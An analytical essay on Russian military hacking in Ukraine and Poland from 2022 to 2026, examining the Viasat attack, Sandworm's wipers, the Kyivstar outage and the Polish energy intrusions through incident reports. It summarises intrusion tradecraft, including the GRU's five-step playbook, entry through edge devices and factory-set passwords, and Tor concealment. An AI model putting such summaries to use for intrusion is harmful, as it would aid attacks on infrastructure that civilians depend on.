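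The attackers may not have wanted these consequences. Guerrero-Saade told MIT Technology Review (*Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion*, 2022) that "the Russians messed it up" and gave the EU a pretext to react. He said earlier Russian wipers had run only on specific devices, but AcidRain had no such safety checks. He and van Amerongen suggest its approach was crude either because the attackers didn't know the modems' software well or because they wanted a tool they could reuse elsewhere.

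It is also unclear whether the attackers could have confined the attack to Ukraine. Santamarta thought deeper access to the network would have let them do so, and took the wide damage as a sign that they lacked it. However, the servers they reached gave them information about the modems, and whoever ran the flooding could single out particular ones. Either way, KA-SAT was publicly known to serve much of Europe, so the attackers could have expected damage in NATO countries even if they did not seek it.

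### What the attackers accepted and what they hid

The attackers accepted that they would be detected. Viasat's staff saw the flooding almost as soon as it began. In the summary of its talk *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*, Viasat said it took 36 hours to establish that the modems' memory had been overwritten.

The attackers also accepted losing their access. Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure. Colaluca said the attackers were still trying in 2023 but had to change their methods far more often.

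The tool itself was a smaller loss. Researchers published an analysis of AcidRain within five weeks, which helped defenders recognise it, but its code could still be used as a weapon. In 2024 analysts found AcidPour, a version that can wipe more kinds of device. CyberScoop reported that the scholar Thomas Rid thought the attack had needed less preparation than people had assumed. If he is right, the attackers had less to lose by using the tool.

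The attackers still hid who they were, logging in to the Turin centre through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. Russia did not claim the attack and has repeatedly denied carrying out any offensive hacking.

The attackers' use of Tor is weaker evidence that they wanted deniability than it looks. A login from a Russian address the night before the invasion might have alerted the company, so they needed to hide their location then even if they did not mind Russia being blamed the next day. Kristina Walter, an NSA official who worked on the case, said the agency had expected attacks on defence contractors but not on a satellite internet provider.

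The denial is a better sign that Russia cared about being blamed, although it can't have fooled many people. Bateman (2022) points out in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that observers generally assumed Russia was behind every significant hack against Ukraine after the invasion, and that Russia's attacks on civilians had harmed its reputation far more than hacking could. But denying the attack had almost no downside, and it may have reduced the pressure to respond on governments that Russia was not fighting, such as those of Germany and France.

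### Tracing the attack to Russia

Ukrainian officials blamed Russian hackers without waiting for a formal investigation. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told the Washington Post that Ukraine had "obvious evidence" of their involvement and did not need to attribute the attack, according to the space news outlet Payload. The same month, newspapers reported that US intelligence analysts suspected the GRU.

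Western governments took longer to blame Russia publicly. The EU, the UK, the US and other allies did so jointly on 10 May 2022, 75 days after the attack. The *Major Cyber Incident* page of EuRepoC, a European database of cyberattacks, wrongly dates this to 10 May 2023. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), in an analysis for the same database, count nearly 20 accusing countries. The EU had never before attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state, according to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022).

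None of these governments named the unit responsible. In the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022), officials call it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible for the Viasat attack, but they name Russian military intelligence (the GRU) only in connection with attacks on Ukrainian government websites and computers in January 2022. Kerttunen and colleagues treat the British assessment as naming the GRU for Viasat too, which the text does not do. The public case against Sandworm rests mainly on work by private researchers and Ukraine's computer emergency response team. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen had only medium confidence in the resemblance between AcidRain and an older Sandworm tool.

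Walter said that the NSA had spent months reaching a definite attribution so that the government could use it to justify sanctions. She also said that the sanctions Western governments announced that week resulted from the attribution, although they were not explicitly tied to the attack. It is hard to tell how much difference the attribution made, since those governments were already imposing sanctions over the invasion. By the same day, the UK had frozen more than £940 billion in bank assets. The attribution probably did Russia some harm, but not much compared with the harm the war had already done it.

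It also came too late to affect the battle Russia had timed the attack for. Russia had given up its original plan within weeks of invading and turned to eastern Ukraine.

### Why the attack came when it did

At about 03:00 UTC on 24 February, the gain from using the access, the expected harm from exposure and the value of keeping the access all favoured an attack.

Russia probably gained the most from the attack by launching it on the day of the invasion. US Secretary of State Blinken (2022) said in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* that the attack aimed to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion. A month earlier, the same attack would have given Ukraine time to replace its equipment and might have warned it that an invasion was near. A few days later, it would have achieved less. According to Kerttunen and colleagues, Ukraine restored its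 satellite and internet connections within two days. Terminals for Starlink, the satellite network run by the American company SpaceX, began arriving four days after the attack.

Russia probably had little to gain by keeping its access to the network. Skylogic was due to stop running the ground equipment later in 2022, so a route in through its Turin centre might not have lasted the year. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had looked at customers' data, which suggests that spying on the network was not their main purpose. Russia would have had more reason to keep the access if it had expected a long war, but its plans for the first weeks suggest it expected a short one.

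Russia had little to lose from being caught because it was about to invade anyway. The Western sanctions were not yet in force when the attackers logged in, but Moscow could expect heavy penalties for the war whatever happened to Viasat. The remaining risk was that damage in NATO countries would provoke a separate response.

All three quantities lead to the same prediction, so the attack can't show which mattered most. High stakes alone could explain it, as could access that was about to lose its value.

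The deadline may also explain some of the carelessness. Bateman thinks the opening attacks would have needed significant planning to coincide with the ground and air assault. Yet the attackers were still trying passwords in Turin the evening before, and if none had worked, they would have missed the moment when the attack was most useful. They may have learned the invasion date late, or they may have waited on purpose to give Viasat less time to find them. Colaluca thought that parts of the attack showed a deep understanding of the network, but that other parts relied on tools already there and could probably have been stopped by better security practices.

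### Did it help the invasion?

Zhora's comments to reporters in March 2022 shaped how people saw the attack. He called it "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war" and declined to say more. Many took him to mean military communications, and MIT Technology Review described an immediate and significant loss for the Ukrainian military. *Invisible Battlefields*, a 2025 article, still calls the impact "devastating".

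On the day Western governments blamed Russia, Zhora suggested that the attack had "partially succeeded". He later gave a different account in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces relied mainly on land lines, which had kept working, and used satellite links only as a backup, so commanders could still coordinate. Zetter checked her recording of the press conference and found that his original answer had not been specifically about the military.

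Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. If Russia was jamming Ukrainian radios, those soldiers would have needed a backup satellite link. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military answered that it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile networks had stayed up.

Bateman finds it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the attack worsened the disruption Ukrainian commanders faced while defending Kyiv. The commanders said that jamming had cut them off from front-line soldiers and grounded their drones. They did not mention Viasat, but he thinks they may not have been able to tell jamming from hacking during a battle. He also warns that the Ukrainian government had reasons to present an upbeat picture of the war, and that a hacked company may want to play down the damage.

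Other experts disagree more sharply about the attack's importance. Bateman quotes Dmitri Alperovitch calling it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history", and James Lewis saying that it gave Russia no military advantage. Both could be nearly right, since few hacking operations have had much effect on a battle. Kerttunen and colleagues judge that the attack's military significance was limited. They suggest that it may have been meant to push Ukrainian leaders onto land lines, which Russia could destroy with ordinary weapons.

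A later episode suggests that the effect of losing a satellite service depends on how heavily an army relies on it. Russian troops were illicitly using thousands of Starlink terminals to coordinate movements and drone strikes until Ukrainian officials had them deactivated in February 2026. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine regained significant territory after Starlink was blocked for Russian forces* (2026) cites a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that this "temporarily yet significantly degraded" Russian capabilities and enabled Ukraine's first territorial gains since 2023. Those Russian units depended on Starlink for their daily operations, while Ukraine's army in 2022, if Zhora is right, did not depend on KA-SAT in the same way.

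The Viasat attack may have backfired. Afterward, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for help, and SpaceX's Starlink became far more useful to Ukraine's army than KA-SAT had been.

The disappointing result is weak evidence of whether the attackers judged the stakes correctly, because they had to decide based on what they expected. An army planning to take Kyiv within days had good reason to value even a few hours of confusion. The result matters more for later decisions, because it gave Russia a reason to expect less from similar attacks.

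### Would the GRU have done this in peacetime?

The Viasat attack alone cannot show that the war made Russia more willing to be caught, because the GRU had already carried out destructive attacks in peacetime. Sandworm cut electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 it released NotPetya, a destructive worm that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The Viasat attack did less harm to other countries than NotPetya did.

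The use of a wiper also does not show whether the war made the GRU more willing to be caught, because wipers are noisy in any case. The war may have affected the decision to attack this network at all, but there is no peacetime version of the Viasat attack to compare it with. Outsiders also cannot see which networks the GRU had broken into but left alone that morning. If it kept quiet access to many other systems, it was still being careful with most of the networks it had broken into.

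## Why Russian hacking in Ukraine became noisier

The Viasat attack was the best known of dozens of Russian attacks that destroyed data or disabled systems in Ukraine in the first months of the war. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) reports more destructive attacks in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. The GRU carried out nearly all the known destructive attacks in both periods, so comparing the periods can show what the war changed.

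Four explanations could account for the increase, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What changed in 2022 | What investigators should find |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | The GRU became readier to be caught | Attacks that give up hidden access which would have lasted; less effort to hide Russia's role |
| Haste | Hackers had less time to prepare | Mistakes, and wipers that run soon after a break-in, mostly around deadlines |
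| Shortage | Commanders wanted more attacks than the GRU had tools, access and staff for | A strong start, then a fall; cheap or recycled tools; pauses between waves |
| Habit | Only the number of targets | Similar attacks before 2022, and other Russian services that stay quiet |

A state may risk being caught more often because it minds exposure less, or because the gains from hacking have grown or the penalties for being caught have shrunk. Willingness here covers both cases, because outsiders can rarely tell them apart.

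Wipers are noisy whatever the motive, so victims noticing these attacks doesn't favour any of the four motives. The hackers' behaviour before the wiper ran and the access they gave up are more useful evidence.

### The GRU's record before 2022

Sandworm cut power to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). The unit caused a second power cut a year later with Industroyer, malware that sends commands directly to grid equipment. In June 2017 it spread NotPetya by tampering with M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, according to a history of the group by the Slovak security firm ESET.

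Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* that both power cuts combined several kinds of damage. Besides switching off the electricity, the hackers disabled backup power supplies, broke communications equipment and wiped computers. They were not trying to make the outages look like accidents.

Russia was already fighting a limited war in eastern Ukraine by then, so these attacks are not a clean peacetime baseline. The attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018 is a better baseline, because Russia had no conflict with the host. Sandworm disrupted the organisers' computers during the opening ceremony. In *APT44*, Mandiant's report on the unit, Roncone, Black and colleagues (2024) think the attack was probably revenge for Russia's suspension over doping.

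Public blame did not stop Sandworm. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian hackers over its earlier attacks, and 16 months later the unit was wiping Ukrainian computers again. This is good evidence that Sandworm was continuing a habit, which is enough to explain why it would wipe a Ukrainian ministry's computers in 2022, even if it had not become more willing to be caught.

But the GRU was not always loud. It disguised NotPetya as ransomware, which criminals use to extort money, and leaked stolen documents through invented people such as Guccifer 2.0. Roncone and colleagues describe the period from 2019 to January 2022 as one of espionage and pre-positioning in Ukraine. Habit explains why the GRU was ready to destroy things, but not why its destructive attacks became much more frequent from February 2022.

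The GRU was more careful to keep damage inside Ukraine during the war than before it. Many experts expected wipers to cause damage around the world in 2022, as NotPetya had, but apart from the Viasat attack this largely did not happen. Bateman found no sign of another self-spreading attack like NotPetya in the first nine months of the war. If the GRU had simply stopped caring about exposure, it would have had little reason to confine its wipers to Ukraine. It may have feared a NATO response, though it may also have had no suitable flaw for a worm to exploit.

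### The opening wave and the fall

The destruction began in mid-January 2022, before the invasion, when hackers attacked Ukrainian government computers with WhisperGate, a wiper that displayed a fake ransom note. The FBI, CISA and NSA later traced it to Unit 29155, a part of the GRU better known for sabotage and assassinations abroad. According to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, the unit's hacking team started in 2012 with a single operator. Its reporters worked this out from leaked emails and from chats in abandoned social media accounts, a trail that shows carelessness the war does not explain.

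On 23 February, the day before the invasion, Russian hackers aimed data-wiping malware at hundreds of Ukrainian systems. Bateman compares three counts of what followed, each measuring something different.

| Who counted | What they counted | First week | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Organisations attacked | 22 | About 3 a week for five weeks, then about 1 a week until late June; almost none in August and September |
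| Mandiant | Destructive attacks, each of which may hit several organisations | 5 | Fewer than 1 a week until October; only 1 from June to September |
| CyberPeace Institute | Publicly reported attacks on civilian systems | A large cluster over the first few weeks | None from April to October |

All three show a burst followed by a steep fall. The number of new tools also fell. Microsoft saw four new kinds of destructive malware in the first week and none between early April and late June, and Mandiant saw none from May to October.

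Bateman considers 25 possible reasons why Russian hacking achieved so little. He gives high importance to two that concern supply: Russia's hacking forces were too small for a war of this size, and they were slow to rebuild capabilities they had used. He thinks it mattered little if, as some people have argued, Russia's leaders did not tell the hackers about the invasion in time for them to prepare. Hackers caught by surprise would have improved with time, but the attacks were at their best in the first days and then got worse.

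Willingness alone can't explain the fall in attacks either. Western sanctions tightened that spring, so Russia had less to lose from being blamed in April than in February. If fear of blame had been holding the GRU back, the attacks should have continued or increased.

Higher stakes explain some of the pattern. Confusion in Ukrainian ministries was most useful to Russia on the first day, and Russian missiles could soon reach many of the same targets. In the first four months, Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and only about 50 destructive cyberattacks. But the later drop in stakes doesn't explain why new hacking tools stopped appearing. That is consistent with an intelligence service having used up its supply.

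The GRU may also have had plenty of access left and been saving it for spying. Roncone and colleagues label August and September 2022 a period of maintaining footholds. Ukraine's cybersecurity agency counted 242 information-gathering operations in the first four months of the war, compared with 56 that affected whether systems worked. Bateman gives little weight to the idea that Russia spared Ukrainian networks to keep using them, since its forces were bombing the same networks. But his argument doesn't settle whether the GRU was keeping quiet inside a ministry's e-mail, which is a different decision from sparing a telephone exchange.

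Russia caused some of the shortage by choosing to hack other countries too. Microsoft found that 64% of the Russian hacking it tracked between late February and June was aimed at organisations in Ukraine, and the other 36% at other countries.

According to Google, the hackers in the opening wave often used access they had gained months earlier and lost it when the victims cleaned up. Google suggests that Russia may have valued destruction more than keeping the access, or that the GRU may have prepared too poorly to keep some routes into the networks while losing others. The first explanation suggests willingness to be caught, while the second is closer to haste. Russia's expectation of a quick victory would have encouraged both.

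A failed attack in April 2022 suggests the GRU still had capable malware in reserve. On 8 April, Sandworm tried to cut power in one region with a new version of Industroyer, after breaking into the utility in February or earlier. Victor Zhora, the senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said the hackers had planned to cut off power to 1.5 to 2 million people. Ukraine's computer emergency team and ESET stopped the attack. Proska and colleagues note that the new version left out several of the original's destructive parts, probably because the hackers had to work faster during the war.

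### The power cut of October 2022

Six months later Sandworm succeeded. It had been inside the network of a Ukrainian electricity distributor since at least June 2022. The hackers first installed a remote-access tool on an internet-facing server. About a month later they added a program to hide their traffic and disguised the program as an ordinary system service. They eventually reached the computer that ran the control system for the company's substations, and may have had access to it for up to three months.

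On 10 October the hackers used the control system's own software to send commands, without needing specialised malware like Industroyer. The commands caused a power cut, probably by opening circuit breakers. One of the hackers' files dates from 23 September, so the attack may have been ready 17 days before they launched it. They launched it as Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the city where the distributor was.

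The hackers stayed hidden for four months and seem to have held a finished weapon until it would do the most harm. That fits an attacker who is careful until the stakes are high enough, and is then willing to give up good access.

The hackers were clumsier at the end. Two days later they ran a wiper across the distributor's office computers, but it did not reach the control system, where they had already been deleting traces by hand. Wiping that system too would have hidden more. Proska and colleagues suspect that different people or teams were not coordinating. The hackers had four months to prepare, so lack of time is a weak explanation.

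In November 2023 Mandiant's Proska and colleagues wrote that they lacked the evidence to say whether the hackers were working with the missile forces. Five months later Roncone and colleagues, also at Mandiant, had high confidence that Sandworm had timed some attacks to coincide with military strikes, and gave this attack as an example. Bateman had been sceptical of most such claims, partly because none of the October 2022 cyberattacks that Microsoft listed seemed to have targeted energy companies.

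In December 2022 he wrote that there was no evidence of a successful Russian attack on Ukrainian industrial control systems since the invasion. He could not have known about this one, because Mandiant did not publish the case until 13 months after it happened. His broader conclusion still holds, because missiles did far more damage to the grid. But the delay shows how much the public record depends on who was watching and when they chose to publish.

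Foreign security companies were watching Ukraine far more closely in 2022 than in 2015, so part of the recorded increase probably comes from better detection. Microsoft spent hundreds of millions of dollars monitoring and securing Ukrainian networks. ESET says its reports rely mostly on data from its own products, so its counts cover its own customers best. Companies also group attacks differently. The *Sandworm Team* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of hacking groups lists ten other names for the same group. None of this can explain a wave of wipers on the day before an invasion, but it is a reason not to read much into small changes from one year to the next.

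### Why the GRU turned to cheap tools

In July 2023 Mandiant described a routine that several GRU teams had been following throughout the war. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant Unveils Russian GRU's Cyber Playbook Against Ukraine* sets out the five steps:

1. Break in through equipment at the edge of the network, such as routers, firewalls and mail servers, where intruders are hard to spot.
2. Explore the network and steal information with tools that are already installed on it.
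3. Gain control of the system that administrators use to change settings on every computer at once.
4. Use that system to send out a wiper or other cheap destructive program.
5. Announce the attack on Telegram, a messaging service popular in both countries, whether or not it worked.

The GRU's routine has three quiet steps followed by two loud ones. Mandiant had moderate confidence that the GRU designed it to work faster and at a larger scale while limiting the risk of detection. The GRU still tried to hide until it ran the wiper.

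Sandworm's wipers also became simpler. Before the war, its destructive tools often did more than erase data, such as stealing passwords or spreading to other computers. During the war it moved to programs that only destroy, according to Roncone and colleagues. (Infosecurity Magazine's summary mistakenly reports the opposite change.) Mandiant calls such tools "low equity", meaning that the GRU loses little when defenders learn to recognise them. In the second year of the war, Sandworm moved on to "no equity" tools, erasing data with ordinary programs such as SDelete, a free Microsoft utility, and WinRAR, which compresses files.

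This could mean that the GRU no longer cared about being caught, since an attacker who expects the victim to notice has no reason to use a stealthy wiper. It could also mean that the GRU had few good tools and badly wanted to keep them. Suppose a team needs a month to write a new wiper, and security companies learn to block each one soon after its first use. The team can then strike about once a month. If it can adapt a public tool in a day, its wipers no longer limit how often it attacks.

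In the Axelrod–Iliev model, a tool that takes no effort to replace is not worth saving, no matter how much the attacker fears exposure. We therefore can't infer from the GRU's choice of easily replaced tools how much it feared being caught.

Cheap tools can even help an attacker hide. Roncone and colleagues think Sandworm values software bought from criminals partly because investigators can't immediately link it to the unit's earlier work. Victims may also mistake the attack for ordinary crime and look no further.

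Roncone and colleagues call Sandworm "highly judicious" about using its most advanced tools, even once it is inside a network. A unit that was only careless, or had stopped minding the loss of its tools, would not ration them. This suggests that a shortage of tools, or at least good management of a limited stock, better explains the noisier hacking.

Hackers can replace a wiper more easily than they can regain access to a target. Roncone and colleagues suggest that Sandworm needed the lulls between waves of attacks to find new ways in, as well as to build new tools. Edge devices, such as routers, made access easier to regain. In a talk in November 2022, reported in SC Media's *Wipe it or exfiltrate*, Mandiant researchers described how footholds on these devices let the GRU both spy and destroy. A wiper that erases the office computers does not necessarily affect the router the hackers came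 in through, so they may be able to return. The GRU may therefore have given up less access with each attack than it seemed.

There is also direct evidence that the hackers rushed. In *GRU's toolkit*, a conference talk, Mandiant analyst Jenkins (2023) calls the destructive tools a "sledgehammer" compared with the scalpel of espionage. Jenkins says the hackers' quick pace led to mistakes in both the tools and their use. Google found that after the first wave, the hackers often ran their wipers sooner after breaking in.

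### Claiming attacks on Telegram

Since 2022 Sandworm has claimed its attacks through at least three front personas on Telegram: XakNet Team, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn and Solntsepyok. Roncone and colleagues found that each had a different relationship with Sandworm. Sandworm's equipment was used to set up a YouTube channel for CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, and the data the persona leaked came from networks Sandworm had broken into.

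One mistake made the connection especially clear. In October 2022, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn boasted on Telegram of a successful wiper attack, but the hackers had run into trouble and the wiper did not run until 35 minutes after the post. Independent activists could not have known about the attack in advance.

The personas also claim attacks that fail. In July 2022 the Ukrainian power company DTEK said it had resisted an attempt to disrupt its operations, and XakNet took responsibility anyway. Mandiant thinks the GRU wants to make its hacking look more powerful than it is and make it seem that ordinary Russians support the war. The GRU benefits when these claims are noticed, so none of the four explanations is needed for this part of the noise. The posts also make attacks easier for outsiders to count.

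The GRU used personas well before 2022, which supports the idea that they are a habit, but their purpose has shifted. According to Infosecurity Magazine, earlier personas such as CyberBerkut and Guccifer 2.0 served partly to mislead people about who was responsible. The newer ones openly side with Russia and mostly exaggerate the damage. They hide very little, so the GRU seems to have stopped worrying about being suspected. The Russian government still has not acknowledged the attacks, which suggests it sees some value in not admitting them.

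Mandiant first attributed the personas XakNet and CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn to the wrong GRU unit, because two GRU units had been operating in the same victim's network. It corrected this after reanalysing the data. Judgements about which GRU unit was careless or patient are less certain than judgements that the GRU was responsible.

### Kyivstar: months of access, burned in a day

At around 5 a.m. on 12 December 2023, hackers began destroying the core network systems of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which has about 24 million subscribers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that the hackers had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and personal computers (*Russian hackers were inside Ukraine telecoms giant for months*, BusinessWorld, 2024).

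Kyivstar subscribers lost phone and internet service for days. Cash machines stopped working and air-raid sirens failed in some regions. The company restored all services by 20 December, according to The Record's *Russian hackers infiltrated Ukrainian telecom giant months before cyberattack*. Its chief executive put the losses in the billions of hryvnias (one billion was worth about $26 million).

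Vitiuk said the hackers had probably tried to get in by March 2023 and had been inside since at least May. They probably had full access from November at the latest. He said that access could have let them locate phones, intercept text messages and perhaps take over Telegram accounts. Solntsepyok claimed responsibility for the attack, and Vitiuk was "pretty sure" that Sandworm had carried it out.

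The company gave a milder account. In the Kyiv Independent's *Reuters* report, a spokesperson says the attack affected "some technological systems", which specialists restored within days. The company also said no subscriber data had leaked. It had an obvious interest in reassuring its customers, while the SBU had reasons to stress how dangerous Russia was. But nobody disputes that the network was down for days, which would be hard to achieve without serious damage.

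The attack on Ukraine's largest phone network fits the explanation that Russia became more willing to be caught better than any other case in the war. Spies rarely get a better source of intelligence, and the hackers gave it up. They had stayed hidden in the network for at least seven months, so they were able to hide and had not been rushed. A shortage of access doesn't explain the choice either, because a unit with little access should be more reluctant to destroy a good source.

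Sandworm may have been less patient at Kyivstar than the seven months suggest. If the hackers did not have full control until November, they may have spent most of that time gaining it, and would then have been ready to attack for about two to six weeks before they did. It is also unclear whether they could have kept their access. About a year earlier, the SBU had caught Sandworm inside another Ukrainian phone operator because the SBU had itself broken into Russian systems, and Sandworm may have feared the same at Kyivstar. Roncone and colleagues warn that defenders who start to remove Sandworm from a network may provoke it into a destructive attack. If the hackers thought they were about to lose their access anyway, they had little to lose by using it for such an attack.

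The timing is also odd because, as Vitiuk pointed out, Russia did not launch a major missile or drone attack while Ukrainians were cut off. It therefore gave up the intelligence without getting the full military benefit. The Ukrainian armed forces did not rely on the network and were largely unaffected. The attack did coincide with President Zelensky's visit to Washington to ask for more aid, and it frightened many people. Vitiuk thought one aim was to deliver a psychological blow. According to Babel, citing *Reuters*, he also said that the hackers had planned several strikes in a row so that customers would overload the other operators. If so, they carried out only part of their plan.

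Vitiuk had no firm explanation for the date. "Maybe some colonel wanted to become a general," he said. He may have been joking, but a sabotage unit that wins credit for a spectacular attack may ignore the intelligence that other agencies lose. Russia's apparent willingness to be caught may partly reflect one unit's willingness to give up intelligence that other agencies valued more than it did.

### Wipers since 2024

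Sandworm has kept up its attacks as the war has gone on. ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributes to the group, almost all of them in Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Deploys New Wiper Malware in Ukraine* (2025) lists government bodies and companies in energy, logistics and the grain trade among the targets between April and September. ESET said in its next summary that the group had intensified its destructive attacks and was using new wipers.

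According to ESET, Sandworm rarely uses a wiper that security software already recognises. It makes small changes to an existing one or switches to a new one. Because the programs are simple, a long list of new names doesn't imply a large investment, and the return of new wipers doesn't necessarily mean the shortage has ended.

Russian hackers made less effort to disguise the second of two attacks using malware that ESET calls ZOV. In January 2024, they used it against a Ukrainian energy company and left what looked like a ransom note on the screens, with a Bitcoin address that did not exist. The note thinly disguised a political attack as a criminal one. In November 2025, they used ZOV against a Ukrainian financial institution, and the screens displayed the letters Z, O and V, which Russian forces paint on their vehicles. This image had no criminal disguise, but it wasn't an admission by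 the state, because pro-Russian volunteers could have left the same letters. Two attacks are also too few to show a trend.

An attack on a Ukrainian grain logistics company in 2025 followed much the same course as the Kyivstar attack, but on a smaller scale. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm*, reports that a group called UAC-0099 got in through a phishing e-mail in July. It installed a previously unknown backdoor that could steal files and take screenshots, and hid the backdoor's traffic in a decentralised network called Yggdrasil. ESET believes that UAC-0099 then passed its access to Sandworm, which wiped the company's data in September.

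The hackers put their effort into the quiet part of the operation, then ended it with a wiper. That would be surprising if the GRU had become careless about detection in general. It looks more like a division of labour, in which one team gains access and another uses it up in destructive attacks. Roncone and colleagues, however, had treated UAC-0099 as part of Sandworm, so the handover may have taken place within a single organisation.

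Russia may also be drawing on its allies. ESET (2026) reports the first documented destructive attack by a group aligned with Belarus, which it says increasingly acts on Russia's behalf. Using a partner's hackers would ease a staff shortage and make blame harder to assign, so either could be the reason.

### The spies who stayed quiet

If the war had made all Russian hackers less careful, Russia's other intelligence services should have become noisier too. The two most important are the FSB, a mainly domestic security service that also spies abroad, and the SVR, the foreign intelligence service.

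Google's table of groups active in 2022 lists two that carried out destructive attacks, Sandworm and FrozenVista. Turla and Coldriver, which Western governments link to the FSB, did not, though Coldriver leaked some of what it stole. In December 2022, Microsoft attributed every destructive attack in support of the war to groups associated with the GRU.

*Backchannel Diplomacy* (Jenkins, Atkins and Black, 2023) found that the SVR's hackers worked faster and focused more on Ukraine in the first half of 2023, as Ukraine began its counteroffensive. They also changed their tools substantially, probably to support the faster pace and to make their work harder for investigators to analyse. They were under time pressure too, but responded by putting more effort into hiding.

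The GRU was divided in the same way. Its Unit 26165, known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, spied and took part in propaganda in 2022, but Google does not list it as having carried out destructive attacks. Sandworm spent most of 2023 on espionage, according to Roncone and colleagues. Each unit's task therefore mattered at least as much as the service it belonged to, so the difference can't simply be that the GRU is reckless and the other services are professional.

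The caution of the quieter spies shows that hidden access was still worth protecting during the war. It does not prove that Russia still feared blame, since spies have to avoid detection in any case. The GRU gave up such access when it judged that the damage from an attack was worth more, or when the unit holding the access did not have to bear the loss.

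## Poland, Iran and the United States: testing the pattern beyond Ukraine

Russia's hacking in Ukraine involves only one state and one enemy, so it can't show whether other states also become more willing to be caught in wartime, or whether Russia takes the same risks with countries it isn't fighting. Attacks on Poland, Iran, Venezuela and an American company in 2025 and 2026 offer a partial test.

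The consequences of being caught hacking depend on the victim's place in the war. An enemy the attacker is already fighting often has few penalties left to impose. An ally that sends the enemy money or weapons but does not fight can still do the attacker a lot of harm by sending more weapons or joining the war. A bystander that supports neither side may respond by cutting trade or giving up its neutrality. If war reduces the consequences of being caught only where the fighting has already begun, states should take less care to hide their hacking of enemies but stay careful with everyone else.

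### The attack on Poland's energy system

Poland, a NATO member, supports Ukraine without fighting, so for Russia it is an ally of the enemy. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a power plant that also supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their only purpose was to destroy.

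The hackers entered the wind and solar farms through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. Many of the controllers that let grid operators monitor and manage the sites remotely still had factory-set passwords. The hackers broke controllers by loading corrupted software onto some and deleting the files on others. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. According to CERT Polska, the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

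Intruders explored the heat and power plant's network and stole information in 2025. CERT Polska found activity between March and July and again late in the year, but could not confirm that the same group was responsible both times. On 29 December the hackers tried to run a wiper called DynoWiper, and security software blocked it. ESET, which examined a blocked attack on a Polish energy company, found that the hackers rebuilt the wiper twice that day after it failed. DynoWiper has no features to hide it from antivirus software. A different wiper, probably written largely by an AI language model, hit the manufacturer.

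Officials disagree about how much danger Poland was in. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said in the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) that the attack never threatened critical infrastructure. Another Polish minister said it came "very close" to causing a blackout, which is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding about the grid. The British government later said 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska describes the plant as supplying heat to its customers. According to ESET, DynoWiper had no functions aimed at industrial equipment, though the hackers may have had other tools that did.

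### The plant that seemed to have broken down

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, to the known targets. Its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped on the morning of the attacks. The company assumed that a contractor doing maintenance had made a mistake, so it reported the outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and the work took more than three months.

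The hackers started from a wind farm they had already broken into. There they reached a mobile router connected to a private data network that the local grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory-set password, and through it they got into the plant's control systems. They explored for about a week. On 29 December they switched several industrial controllers to stop mode and locked them with a password. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs quickly enough that no customer lost heat.

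Afterwards the hackers corrupted the controller they had come in through and reset the router and firewall at the wind farm. This erased most of the logs, but it also slowed repairs, so hiding evidence may not have been the only aim. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the route only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through the reset. At the larger plant, the hackers had connected through Tor and through hijacked servers. They accepted that Poland would notice more than 30 sites broken on the same day, but they still tried to hide who they were.

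### FSB or Sandworm?

CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers behind the attack largely matched networks that Cisco and the FBI had described earlier, used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Western governments link the group to the FSB's Centre 16, a signals intelligence unit. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told the Kyiv Independent that the unit had spent 12 years getting into critical infrastructure around the world and, as far as he had seen, had "never pulled the trigger" (The Kyiv Independent's *Russia forged new cyber weapons to attack Ukraine. Now they're going international*).

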